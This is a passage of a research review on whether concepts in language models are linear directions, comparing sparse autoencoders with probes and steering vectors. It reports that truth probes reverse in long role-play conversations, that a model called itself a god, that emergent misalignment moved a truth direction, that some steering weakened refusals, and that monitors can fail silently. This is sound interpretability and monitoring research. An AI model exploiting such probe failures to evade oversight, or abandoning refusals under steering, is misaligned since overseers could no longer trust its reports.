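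They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, yet nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to answer correctly after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely.

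Sutter and colleagues ran the most direct test, using networks whose algorithm they had chosen. The condition "A and B, or B and C" is logically the same as "B, and either A or C", but the two versions have different intermediate variables. In a network trained to use the first version, a linear map at the second layer scored perfectly for that version and about 75% for the other, so it identified the right algorithm. With a nonlinear map, the difference almost disappeared. In a network trained to use the second version, a linear map again identified the right algorithm, and a nonlinear map scored perfectly for both.

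### Which limits on nonlinear maps would help?

One option is to limit the complexity of the map, which excludes lookup tables. A limit would have helped with the largest Pythia model, where maps of one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training. But nobody has a principled way to choose the limit. Researchers had the same argument earlier about nonlinear probes, and proposals such as counting the bits needed to describe the probe never settled it. Linear maps aren't fully reliable either, since some scored higher than the model itself did on the task.

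An edit's complexity can also be limited without requiring the edit to be linear. For a GRU with 64 units, the onion edit has 2,176 learned numbers: 30 token vectors of 64 entries each, plus four numbers for each entry of the state. A rotation of the same space has 2,016 free parameters. Because these counts are close, extra flexibility is unlikely to explain why the onion edit worked 87% of the time and the linear edits at most 1%.

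Testing the map on new inputs rules out memorisation only if those inputs contain nothing the map could have memorised in training. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new names, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained model and remained perfect on the trained one. In the pair-comparison task, however, the inputs were random vectors, so the test objects were always new, and the map still exceeded 80% on an untrained network. A map that has learned a general solution to the task can pass this test even if the network has not learned the task.

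Random-network controls deal with that case. If a map scores as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, its score isn't evidence about what training produced. But researchers can't use this control to choose between two algorithms that both fit the trained network, as in the experiment with two versions of the same condition. To avoid choosing the wrong one, they need to test the method on networks whose algorithm they already know, and reject the method if it doesn't distinguish that algorithm from its rivals.

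Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is some reason to believe the features are linear. Otherwise, they see no way around a trade-off between complexity and accuracy. A researcher can also commit to a particular nonlinear shape in advance, as Csordás and colleagues did when the gates suggested a scale that shrinks with position. Such a hypothesis makes predictions that a flexible map does not. For example, researchers could fit the scale on the first six positions of a sequence and check whether the same formula gives the right edit for the last three.

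## Does a direction keep its meaning when the context changes?

Latent labels and steering vectors both depend on a direction keeping the same meaning across contexts. Even an ordinary one-dimensional direction would break this assumption if it stood for one thing at the start of a conversation and something else ten messages later. An onion representation does not have this problem, because its code, though unusual, is the same for every sequence. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption with a direction for factuality.

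### A probe for factuality

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about basic science and the model's identity, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with "yes" correct as often as "no". They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as though the model had already answered. They then trained a linear probe on the activations at the answer token to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, keeping a tenth of the questions for testing. Because they supplied the answers, they could test ones that the model would never give.

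They summarised the results with a margin score:

margin = sum over questions of (probe output for the correct answer − probe output for the incorrect answer)

If the probe outputs 3 for the correct answer and −2 for the incorrect one, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the outputs later become −1 and 1, it adds −2. The subtraction cancels any shift that affects both answers equally. A negative margin means the probe scores the incorrect answers higher overall, though a few questions with large differences could dominate the sum.

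The first test used a short prompt in which the user declares "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, including the false statement that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The announcement alone made the probe much worse at separating new correct answers from incorrect ones, and after the examples the margin was negative, meaning the probe scored incorrect answers higher than correct ones. A probe for ethics reversed in the same way, and both reversals also appeared, less cleanly, in another model, Qwen3 14B.

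Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe was detecting which answer the situation called for, since this normally matches the truth. They therefore trained a more robust probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, labelling answers by whether they were actually true, because a direction that tracks the expected answer cannot fit those labels.

### Conversations that reverse the reading

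The robust probe also reversed when the researchers replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was about whether a language model is conscious, and in the other a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the readings for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin became negative for questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The chakras conversation is the clearer test because its correct answers are less open to dispute.

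Gemma's own answers changed in much the same pattern. The table gives the share it answered correctly.

| Questions | No earlier context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | | 0% |

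The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. An added exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies moved the readings in the chakras conversation substantially back towards the correct answers, but the margin did not become positive again.

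Stories had a much weaker effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed Gemma's readings, and one about a language model becoming conscious changed them only somewhat more. The reversal also depended on model size. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion one showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of the context.

To test steering, the researchers fitted another direction at the token before the answer, where it predicts whether the answer will be "yes". Adding this direction made "yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but less likely after the chakras conversation. A researcher who tested it only on short prompts, or only in the consciousness conversation, would have missed this failure.

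The reversal in steering could have happened even if the direction kept its meaning. On opposite day, an edit that changes the model's stored answer from "no" to "yes" should make it say "no", because later layers reverse the answer. The steering direction also differs from the factuality direction, which the researchers measured only after the answer and so could not test causally. They acknowledge that they tried few conversations and concepts, that asking a question might itself change the role the model is playing, and that they did not find the mechanism behind the changes.

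### Did the encoding move, or was the label wrong?

The model's encoding of factuality may have moved during the conversation, or the probe may always have measured something else, such as what the character the model is playing would sincerely assert. The robust probe rules out one such alternative, the answer the instructions call for, but it does not rule out the character's view.

| Situation | True answer | Answer the instructions call for | Answer the character holds true |
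|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite day | Yes | No | Yes |
| General fact after the chakras conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False claim about chakras after that conversation | No | Yes | Yes |

The robust probe's training data covered only ordinary questions and opposite day. The truth and the character's view agree in both, so a direction for either would fit the data perfectly. A direction for the character's view would give the wrong answer about chakras even if the direction had not changed.

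The stable readings for general facts are also evidence against the simplest version of a moving encoding, in which the whole factuality direction reverses. If that had happened, the readings for general facts would have reversed too. The encoding would have to move for one topic only. That is possible if truth has several directions, some general and some specific to a subject. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes this hypothesis by Ying and colleagues.

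The direction might also have kept its meaning while the model came to treat the claims about chakras as true. Lampinen and colleagues think role-play is more likely than a change in what the model knows, because the readings change so quickly to match each speaker in the argument.

To tell whether the encoding moved or the probe was mislabelled, researchers would need examples in which the truth, the instructions and the character's view vary independently. They could train one probe on many such contexts and test it on new conversations. If it correctly identifies the truth throughout the chakras conversation, the model had a fixed direction for truth and the earlier probe was mislabelled. If no single probe works, but separate probes trained before and after the conversation both work and have different directions, the encoding moved. Researchers would have to train each probe several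 times to measure how much its direction varies by chance.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, carried out part of this test. They used prompts to make three models, including Gemma 3 27B, play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They then put both the character's false answer and the ordinary assistant's correct one under the same character prompt. Many of the eight existing probes they tested could not tell these answers apart correctly.

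Three further tests use cases where truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the correct answer to "What is 7+6?", written "(13)", breaks a formatting instruction, while the incorrect answer, "[11]", follows it. In another, false answers are more likely than true ones. In the third, false answers match what a character privately believes. Every existing probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three and separated true from false best under the character prompts.

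A fixed direction can therefore track the truth, or at least the default assistant's view of it, while the model plays a character who denies it. This favours the explanation that earlier probes had the wrong label. But the test used single questions under character prompts, so the new probe still has to be shown to work in a conversation like the one about chakras.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports that prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin changed what the model said but had little effect on a truth probe's scores. Falsehoods that the character would have believed scored higher than comparable falsehoods that the character would have rejected. But they still scored closer to false statements than to true ones, even after the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of the character's speech.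 Perhaps the scores changed little because an announced historical role works more like a story than like a conversation that drifts into a role. By contrast, *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that the scores from a probe fitted at the first turn on Qwen2.5-7B move with the answer that the model keeps later.

Sturgeon and colleagues did find a direction that moved, but only after they changed the model's weights. They trained a version of Llama with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave harmfully in general. Truth probes trained on the ordinary and misaligned versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, an angle of roughly 55 degrees. Probes retrained after the historical role-play stayed close to the original, so chance differences between probes probably don't explain the shift.

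### Dictionaries that ignore the order of the text

A sparse autoencoder faces a related difficulty because it processes each token's activation separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, work out what its loss implies about a sequence. The loss adds a sparsity penalty R(z) for every token. Minimising a sum of penalties is the same as maximising a product of probabilities, which for two tokens is

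P(z₁, z₂) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × exp(−λR(z₂))

A joint probability that splits into a product like this describes independent events. The autoencoder is therefore built on the assumption that the concepts at one token are independent of those at the next, and that the number of active concepts has the same distribution at every position.

Real activations fit neither assumption. The researchers found that activations vary along steadily more dimensions as a text goes on, and that the correlation between tokens depends on their position. The preceding 500 activations could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, 500 random vectors would account for only about 22% of the variance of a random activation.

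The assumption doesn't prevent a latent from staying active through a whole paragraph, because the training data can outweigh it. But Lubana and colleagues prove that when an activation needs more latents than the sparsity limit allows, neighbouring points on a smooth surface must use different sets of latents, even if the reconstruction is good. A topic that persists through a story can therefore appear as a changing set of latents, although the model's representation of it changes smoothly.

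Their replacement, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a predictable part and a novel part:

x = Dzₚ + Dzₙ

Here D is the dictionary, zₚ is a code that an attention layer builds from earlier tokens, and zₙ is an ordinary sparse code for whatever remains. Only zₙ, the novel part, has to be sparse. On web text, the method had the same reconstruction error as the best standard autoencoder (0.139), and the differences on stories and code were small.

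In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar when the tokens came from the same event than when they came from different events, while codes from standard autoencoders had low similarity in both cases. The predictable codes also grouped words according to the correct reading in sentences that mislead a reader, such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. The standard codes grouped them according to the misleading reading.

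Some of this smoothness comes from the design, because a code averaged from earlier tokens changes slowly. An intervention gives stronger evidence. The researchers gave the model random walks over a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words, then replaced the predictable code for one node with the code for another. The model's next-word predictions changed as the graph required for four of the nine nodes, and no other code had this effect for any of them. Training was sometimes unstable on Llama, however, and the division worked poorly in a late layer.

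*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) makes a smaller change. It keeps the ordinary encoder but reserves 20% of the latents for high-level content, such as the subject of a passage. An extra loss term rewards these latents for having similar values at adjacent tokens and different values in unrelated texts. Without the comparison to unrelated texts, the latents could satisfy this term by staying constant everywhere.

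Probes on these dictionaries identified a passage's subject much better than probes on standard ones, and identified parts of speech almost as well. On Gemma-2-2B, the dictionaries explained 0.75 of the variance, compared with 0.76 for BatchTopK. The dictionary as a whole was no smoother than BatchTopK. Its high-level latents changed less from token to token and its low-level latents changed more, so the new term mainly separated slowly changing content from quickly changing content. Steering with the high-level latents produced more coherent text, whereas strong steering with standard latents often made the model repeat a word.

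When the researchers joined unrelated texts together, some latents stayed active after the text about their subject had ended. A biology latent that does this may indicate that biology has appeared in the context more than that the current passage is about biology. A label based on short excerpts wouldn't show this difference.

Both designs help a dictionary track content that persists, but each atom still has the same direction in every text. If a conversation changes what an atom represents, neither design can correct the atom's label.

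### One concept in images and text

A concept's direction can also differ between text and images. Vision-language models such as CLIP embed images and captions in a shared space, and researchers often assume that a concept has the same direction in both. To test this, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (*Same Concept, Different Directions*, 2026) trained separate sparse autoencoders on image and caption embeddings from four models. They matched image latents with caption latents that tended to be active on the same image-caption pairs, then compared the matched latents' atoms.

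Even the best-matched atoms usually pointed in noticeably different directions. The two latents for baseball in CLIP had a cosine of 0.58, again an angle of about 55 degrees. Part of the gap could come from training, since two autoencoders can learn different atoms even from the same activations. Comparing two dictionaries trained only on images would show how much.

The researchers prove that a single dictionary with enough latents should learn separate atoms for the image and caption directions, because that minimizes reconstruction error. If an added training term forces both directions onto one atom, the best position for that atom is midway between them. For the baseball directions, this loses (1 − 0.58)/2, or 21%, of the concept's squared length.

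Their solution is to keep the two dictionaries separate and match their latents after training. The matched latents found the right caption for a picture on the first attempt 16.0% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the best alternative, but were slightly worse than that alternative at classifying images (25.1% against 26.6%). This works because anyone can tell a picture from a caption and choose the correct dictionary. A conversation has no such clear marker to show when the context has changed and the old labels no longer apply.

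### Steering that adapts to the context

Representation engineers can vary the edit with the text. Zou and colleagues already did this with contrast vectors, which they computed by running each input under two opposite prompts. *HyperSteer* (2025) describes a second network that generates a steering vector, and the best version of this network takes the model's activations for the current prompt as an input.

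Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, instead make small learned changes to the matrices that control attention. Each attention score is a dot product between two vectors, called the query q and the key k. If the new matrices change these by Δq and Δk, the dot product changes by

q · Δk + Δq · k + Δq · Δk

The queries and keys depend on the text, so the same learned changes have different effects in different contexts. Each change still writes into a fixed low-dimensional subspace, and the context determines where in that subspace it writes. The full effect is more complicated because it passes through attention and many later layers.

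The researchers trained MetaSteer, one set of changes per model, on preferred and rejected responses for many concepts, then tested it on new concepts. AxBench scores whether the concept is present, how well the response follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. On Llama-3.1-8B, MetaSteer's combined score was 1.55, compared with 1.32 for prompting. It beat the best baseline on all six models, both on AxBench and in a test of steering the output language. On personality traits, it was slightly ahead on three models and slightly behind on the other three. These results don't show how much adapting to context helps, because MetaSteer also had extensive training on preferences. A fairer test would compare it with a fixed vector trained on the same data.

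Jafari and colleagues also compared MetaSteer's average effect for each of 150 concepts with an ordinary steering vector. The two agreed most for broad changes, such as the output language or format, and least for concepts such as how an argument develops. This suggests that a single vector is most likely to be enough for broad changes, although low agreement does not rule out some other fixed direction for the remaining concepts.

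Jafari and colleagues found that the method can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests in some contexts. None of their tests included a conversation that reverses a fixed vector's effect, as the one about chakras did, so the tests don't show whether MetaSteer avoids that failure.

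## Which programme loses more if the assumption fails?

A sparse dictionary relies on thousands or millions of concepts being linear directions, while a steering vector relies on this for only one. How much a programme loses depends not only on how much of its claim would be false, but also on whether its usual measurements would reveal the problem and how hard it would be to fix. The table covers these three factors for four ways in which a concept might not be a single fixed direction. "Vector" covers both probes and steering vectors.

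| Encoding | Method | What no longer holds | Would the usual measurements reveal it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several dimensions | Dictionary | Each latent as a separate concept | No, reconstruction stays good | Group the latents, or train blocks |
| | Vector | Full control through one direction | Yes, if the tests cover several values | Fit more directions |
| Curve | Dictionary | The same, and the labels also omit the order of the values | No, reconstruction stays good | Hard, because grouping is unreliable |
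| | Vector | Intermediate values and shifts along the curve | Only if someone tests them | Fit a curve, if the values have a known order |
| Magnitude | Dictionary | Latent values as strengths | Not reliably | Hard, because it needs the right guess about the code |
| | Vector | Linear reading, and scaling an edit up or down | Yes, probe accuracy collapses | Equally hard |
| Context-dependent | Dictionary | Labels outside the texts behind them | No, reconstruction doesn't involve labels | Recheck every label in every kind of context |
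| | Vector | Readings and edits far from the examples | Only in new contexts | Add those contexts to the examples |

### What each failure damages

If a concept fills a plane, a dictionary can still reconstruct every activation, because a few atoms can span the plane. But it would be a mistake to treat each atom as a separate concept. A single steering vector can't set two coordinates independently, but a researcher with labelled examples can fit a second direction, as Engels and colleagues did with their probe for the circle of weekdays. Even five directions did not give reliable control over refusal in general contexts, but that failure was at least easy to see in the model's responses.

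A curve is a bigger problem for the dictionary, because a list of labels leaves out which values are neighbours. Reconstruction scores don't reveal this. The dictionaries in which Bhalla and colleagues found dilution all explained over 85% of the variance. A single concept that accounts for 0.1% of the variance could also vanish from the reconstruction and lower the score by only 0.001. Testing a steering vector only on the switch from Monday to Thursday would miss the problems with partial steps and other starting days.

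Magnitude coding is the most hypothetical case, because nobody seems to have published an example in a transformer. The failure is easy to detect with vectors: in the smallest recurrent networks, a linear probe recovered only 1% of the sequences, though someone might wrongly conclude that the information was absent. A dictionary could reconstruct the same activations well even though its latent values, which look like strengths, encoded positions in a list. Both programmes are hard to repair, because an unrestricted nonlinear map can find concepts that the network doesn't use.

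Context-dependent encoding is the hardest failure to notice. A dictionary could reconstruct every activation in the chakras conversation perfectly even if its label for a "true statement" latent no longer applied. A probe's high accuracy on held-out questions can hide the same problem if those questions resemble the training data. Lampinen and colleagues found the reversals only by replaying whole conversations. But a probe is much easier to repair, since researchers can train a new one on better examples, as von Klinski and colleagues did. To repair a dictionary, they would have to recheck thousands of labels.

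### The case that dictionaries lose more

Researchers who want a full decomposition need the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* raises the possibility of listing all of a model's features and checking whether they are safe. One dangerous concept encoded differently would be enough to defeat this check, because it might be missing from the list or spread across latents with harmless labels. If 1% of a million labels were wrong, people relying on them would not know which 10,000 latents were mislabelled.

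Bhalla and colleagues add that a researcher who looks at the pieces of a curve one at a time may miss their meaning or, worse, invent a false one. Researchers can search for groups of latents that belong together, but Bhalla and colleagues call this "a workaround, not a solution".

A vision-language model provides another example of reconstructions that score well but can seriously damage performance. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on LLaVA-NeXT, which answers questions about images. The dictionaries were fairly competitive with those for text-only models on the usual measure, which is how much prediction loss the reconstructions avoid. Replacing the activations at image tokens alone reduced accuracy only slightly on question-answering benchmarks. But when the researchers replaced the activations at every token, accuracy fell to near chance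 and the model stopped giving coherent answers. They suspect that the dictionaries had seen too few texts like the benchmark questions, so the failure need not involve curvature.

The main defence of dictionaries is that good reconstruction preserves the geometry. If every reconstruction lies within a distance e of the original activation, the distance between any two points changes by at most 2e, so a circle remains very nearly a circle. Bhalla and colleagues checked this on the curves for days and colours. For each curve, they projected the activations onto the subspace spanned by the atoms of the three most relevant latents. This recovered the continuous shape more faithfully than plotting the latent values did.

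Preserving the geometry is a good reason to keep existing dictionaries, because researchers can regroup the latents later without retraining. It is a weaker defence of the programme's claim, because the original activations contain the same geometry and copying them unchanged would preserve it perfectly. Researchers train a dictionary to turn activations into parts that a person can understand, and a circle split into 30 pieces with unrelated labels falls short of that even if no information is lost.

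### The case that vectors lose more

Bartoszcze and colleagues say the practical tools of representation engineering are "fundamentally dependent" on representations that linear operations can adjust. If the linearity assumption fails, they doubt that researchers could find settings that work across many problems. They also warn that even if every concept is linear, one intervention may amplify or cancel another under superposition.

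A wrong steering vector also has more immediate consequences than a wrong label. It changes the output as soon as someone uses it, whereas a researcher misled by a label may still check it before acting. The direction that made "yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation made it less likely after the one about chakras, so an operator could have got the opposite of the intended effect. An operator with only one vector may have nothing to compare it with.

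But representation engineers start with a named concept and examples of it, so they can refit the concept with a different tool. Bartoszcze and colleagues mention concept activation regions, which replace a probe's flat boundary with one that can bend, and report that these give more accurate explanations. For steering, a researcher can move activations along a fitted curve. This reply is strong for weekdays or ages, where the values and their order are known, but weaker for honesty, because two groups of examples don't show whether there are intermediate values or what they are.

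If the assumption fails, the dictionary programme stands to lose more of what it claims, while representation engineering is more likely to do harm before anyone notices. Representation engineering's top-down approach can survive without linear directions, since it also includes probes with nonlinear decision boundaries, but many of its current tools depend on them.

### AxBench

Several benchmarks compare the two programmes directly. The best known is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which Jafari and colleagues used to test MetaSteer. It compares ways of detecting and steering concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. The concepts came from existing labels for the latents of Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders.

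For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and the researchers paired these with 72 that did not. The detection test also contained difficult negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For steering, the researchers gave the model ten ordinary instructions and tried 14 strengths, choosing the best on five instructions and scoring it on the other five. Another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

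The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection score is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
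| Autoencoder latent that best fits the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Dictionaries scored below the difference in means on both tasks. Much of the detection gap came from poor labels, since choosing the latent with the training examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Dilution could also lower a labelled latent's score, because the latent would cover only part of its concept, but the score alone could not distinguish this from careless labelling. Better selection did not improve steering. The linear probe had almost the highest detection score in the table but the lowest steering score, which shows even more clearly that detection and steering need different vectors.

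The method of choosing a direction matters more than the programme it comes from. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, Wu, Yu and colleagues trained a single vector on pairs of responses. They trained it so that adding it would make the response with the concept more likely than the one without it, and removing its direction from the activations would do the reverse. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the trained vector scored 0.892, compared with 0.322 for the difference in means, 0.191 for the autoencoder and 1.075 for prompting. The three interventions on the activations each use one direction, so differences in linearity can't explain the large gaps between them.

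On the newer and larger Gemma-3-27B, the trained vector scored 1.269. With the same training objective, LoRA and LoReFT, which make learned changes of up to four dimensions at each of several layers, scored 0.982 and 0.436. The gap may not mean that concepts are one-dimensional, because more flexible methods are also harder to train, and the researchers think a longer search for good settings might improve them. Vectors also beat prompting when users told Gemma-3-12B to ignore an instruction to avoid some content. Subtracting a multiple of the vector from the activations scored 0.870 for suppression, while a prompt before the user's message scored 0.427.

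Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated dictionaries. They relabelled the latents of Gemma-2-9B by comparing each latent's activity with the tags people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" in the sports forum. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. Steering with these latents scored close to the LoRA result from AxBench, but below prompting. Also selecting latents for their effect on the output made little difference, so a latent that matched a topic in text the model read usually produced that topic when used for steering.

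Jørgensen and Hansen's test was easier than AxBench in one respect, because they kept only the concepts for which the dictionary had a good latent, while AxBench started with a concept and used whatever latent went with it. Prompting also improved with their labels, probably because the labels were simpler. The improvement in steering therefore supports the claim that dictionaries contain many good directions, but not the claim that they contain one for whatever concept a user wants. Jørgensen and Hansen still consider feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it for research more than for products.

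Other work on choosing latents supports the same conclusion. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that selecting latents by their effect on the model's confidence in its next token improved steering in three models. The relative gain was smallest in the largest model, Gemma-2-9B. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a filter that uses both the texts that activate a latent and the latent's effect on the output. Averaged over different fractions of concepts kept, the filter scored about 0.17, which is 23.2% above the unfiltered baseline of 0.140. The difference in means scored 0.178 on the same model and layer without dropping any concepts.

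### Why these scores don't measure exposure

AxBench compares directions with other directions. If a concept lies on a curve, neither a dictionary atom nor a difference in means can fully capture it, because each is a single direction. The gap between their scores shows which direction works better, but not how much either method loses because of the curve. The choice of concepts also favours dictionaries, because every concept in AxBench came from a latent's label, which leaves out any concept for which the dictionary had no labelled latent.

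*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to the question because some of its 23 methods are nonlinear. One rotates the activation towards a target without changing its length. Another, ODESteer, takes several small steps and recalculates the direction after each one. A third uses a separate network to calculate how the activation should move. The researchers tested Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on 500 AxBench-style concepts. They measured the strength of the concept and the side effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, resistance to harmful requests and other abilities.

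Every activation-editing method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. One learned method, which adjusts its strength at each token, raised the concept score for Gemma-2-9B by 1.30 points out of 2 but reduced the other measures by an average of 0.12 after rescaling. With prompts in other languages, the concept often still appeared, but the responses became less fluent and less relevant.

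None of the nonlinear methods escaped this trade-off, though at least one might have if straight paths were the only problem with steering. This is weak evidence that something else limits steering on these concepts. It is weak because a nonlinear method can follow the wrong curve, and because prompting is an unusually difficult baseline to beat on models trained to follow instructions. In addition, most of the concepts are topics that a response either includes or doesn't, so the path between values hardly matters.

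### When an atom matches a steering vector

If a dictionary and a steering vector pick out the same direction, this may not be independent confirmation that the model stores the concept there, even though only the steering vector was made from labelled examples. Rajaram and colleagues found such agreement in LLaVA-NeXT. They made 50 steering vectors, each from the difference in mean activations between two random image classes, and looked for small combinations of dictionary atoms that pointed the same way. Twenty atoms out of about 32,000 reproduced most of a vector's effect on the model's descriptions.

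This agreement is unlikely to be chance. With the same number of random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best 20 combined would reach a cosine of only about 0.3 with a given vector. The dictionary had evidently learned directions that matter for recognising images. But the agreement doesn't show that the concepts are linear, because both methods can only return linear directions, and they work on the same activations.

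Suppose the days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle centred on the origin, and a dictionary has one atom per day, with Monday's at (1, 0). A researcher makes a steering vector for Monday by taking the difference in means between texts about Monday and texts about the other days. All seven days average to the centre of the circle, so the other six average to (−0.17, 0), and the steering vector is (1.17, 0). Its cosine with Monday's atom is exactly 1, although the days lie on a curve.

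Now suppose that each day has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. The difference in means is then Monday's direction minus a sixth of each of the others, and its cosine with Monday's atom is 0.93. In this example, the agreement is slightly worse when the linear hypothesis is true. A match still helps rule out some mistakes, such as a steering vector that picked up a formatting quirk in its examples. But to distinguish a circle from seven separate directions, a researcher has to look at other days as well as Monday. On the circle, the atoms for neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, while perpendicular directions would have a cosine of zero.

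### Discovery, monitoring and control

Which programme loses more depends on what it is used for. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept from tasks in which the researcher is trying to discover it. They argue that the poor results for dictionaries, including those on AxBench, come from tasks of the first kind. They also report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave dictionaries a lower priority after such results.

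Dictionaries have the least competition in discovery, because nobody can collect contrasting examples of a concept they haven't thought of. The successes that Peng and colleagues cite include finding which concepts in a headline predict how many readers engage with it (work Movva also led), and which concepts a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. A curved concept does limited damage to discovery, because a fragment of it can still be a useful lead. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle from such fragments.

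The risk is much greater when a researcher concludes that something is absent. A latent for cold weather is good evidence that the model represents temperature in some form, but the lack of a latent for deception would be poor evidence that the model doesn't represent deception, since the concept might be split across several latents or missing from the dictionary. If the assumption fails, it therefore seriously weakens a claim that a dictionary's list of concepts is complete, but matters much less when the dictionary is used to find things worth testing.

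Probes have the advantage in monitoring, which means watching for a known concept. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on Gemma-2-9B's latents did not beat classifiers trained directly on its activations, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. We should expect this, because a dictionary computes its latents from the activation and can lose information but not add any.

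The gap between the two programmes is wider for concepts that lie on a curve, such as the days of the week. If the days are equally common, a monitor that relies only on a sparse dictionary's Monday latent would miss six in seven mentions, while a probe trained on all seven days could learn to detect them all. Either monitor can fail without warning when the context changes. The probe is then easier to retrain, provided someone notices the problem and can label examples from the new context.

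Control with fixed steering vectors depends heavily on the assumption, even when the vectors come from a dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues point out that changing one latent can push an activation off a curve instead of along it. In the weekday example, adding the Monday atom to an activation for Thursday gives (0.10, 0.43), which is less than half as far from the centre as a real weekday and lies in a direction midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Also turning off the Thursday latent gives exactly Monday, but the researcher has to know that the two latents belong to the same concept.

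Control is also the main promise of representation engineering, so that programme loses more if control fails. Switching between two known values may still work, and so may a reading that needs only a threshold. Gradual changes, combinations of several edits and use in long conversations are much less secure. For those, a researcher would need evidence that the edit works at the intended strength and in the intended context, whatever the concept's shape.
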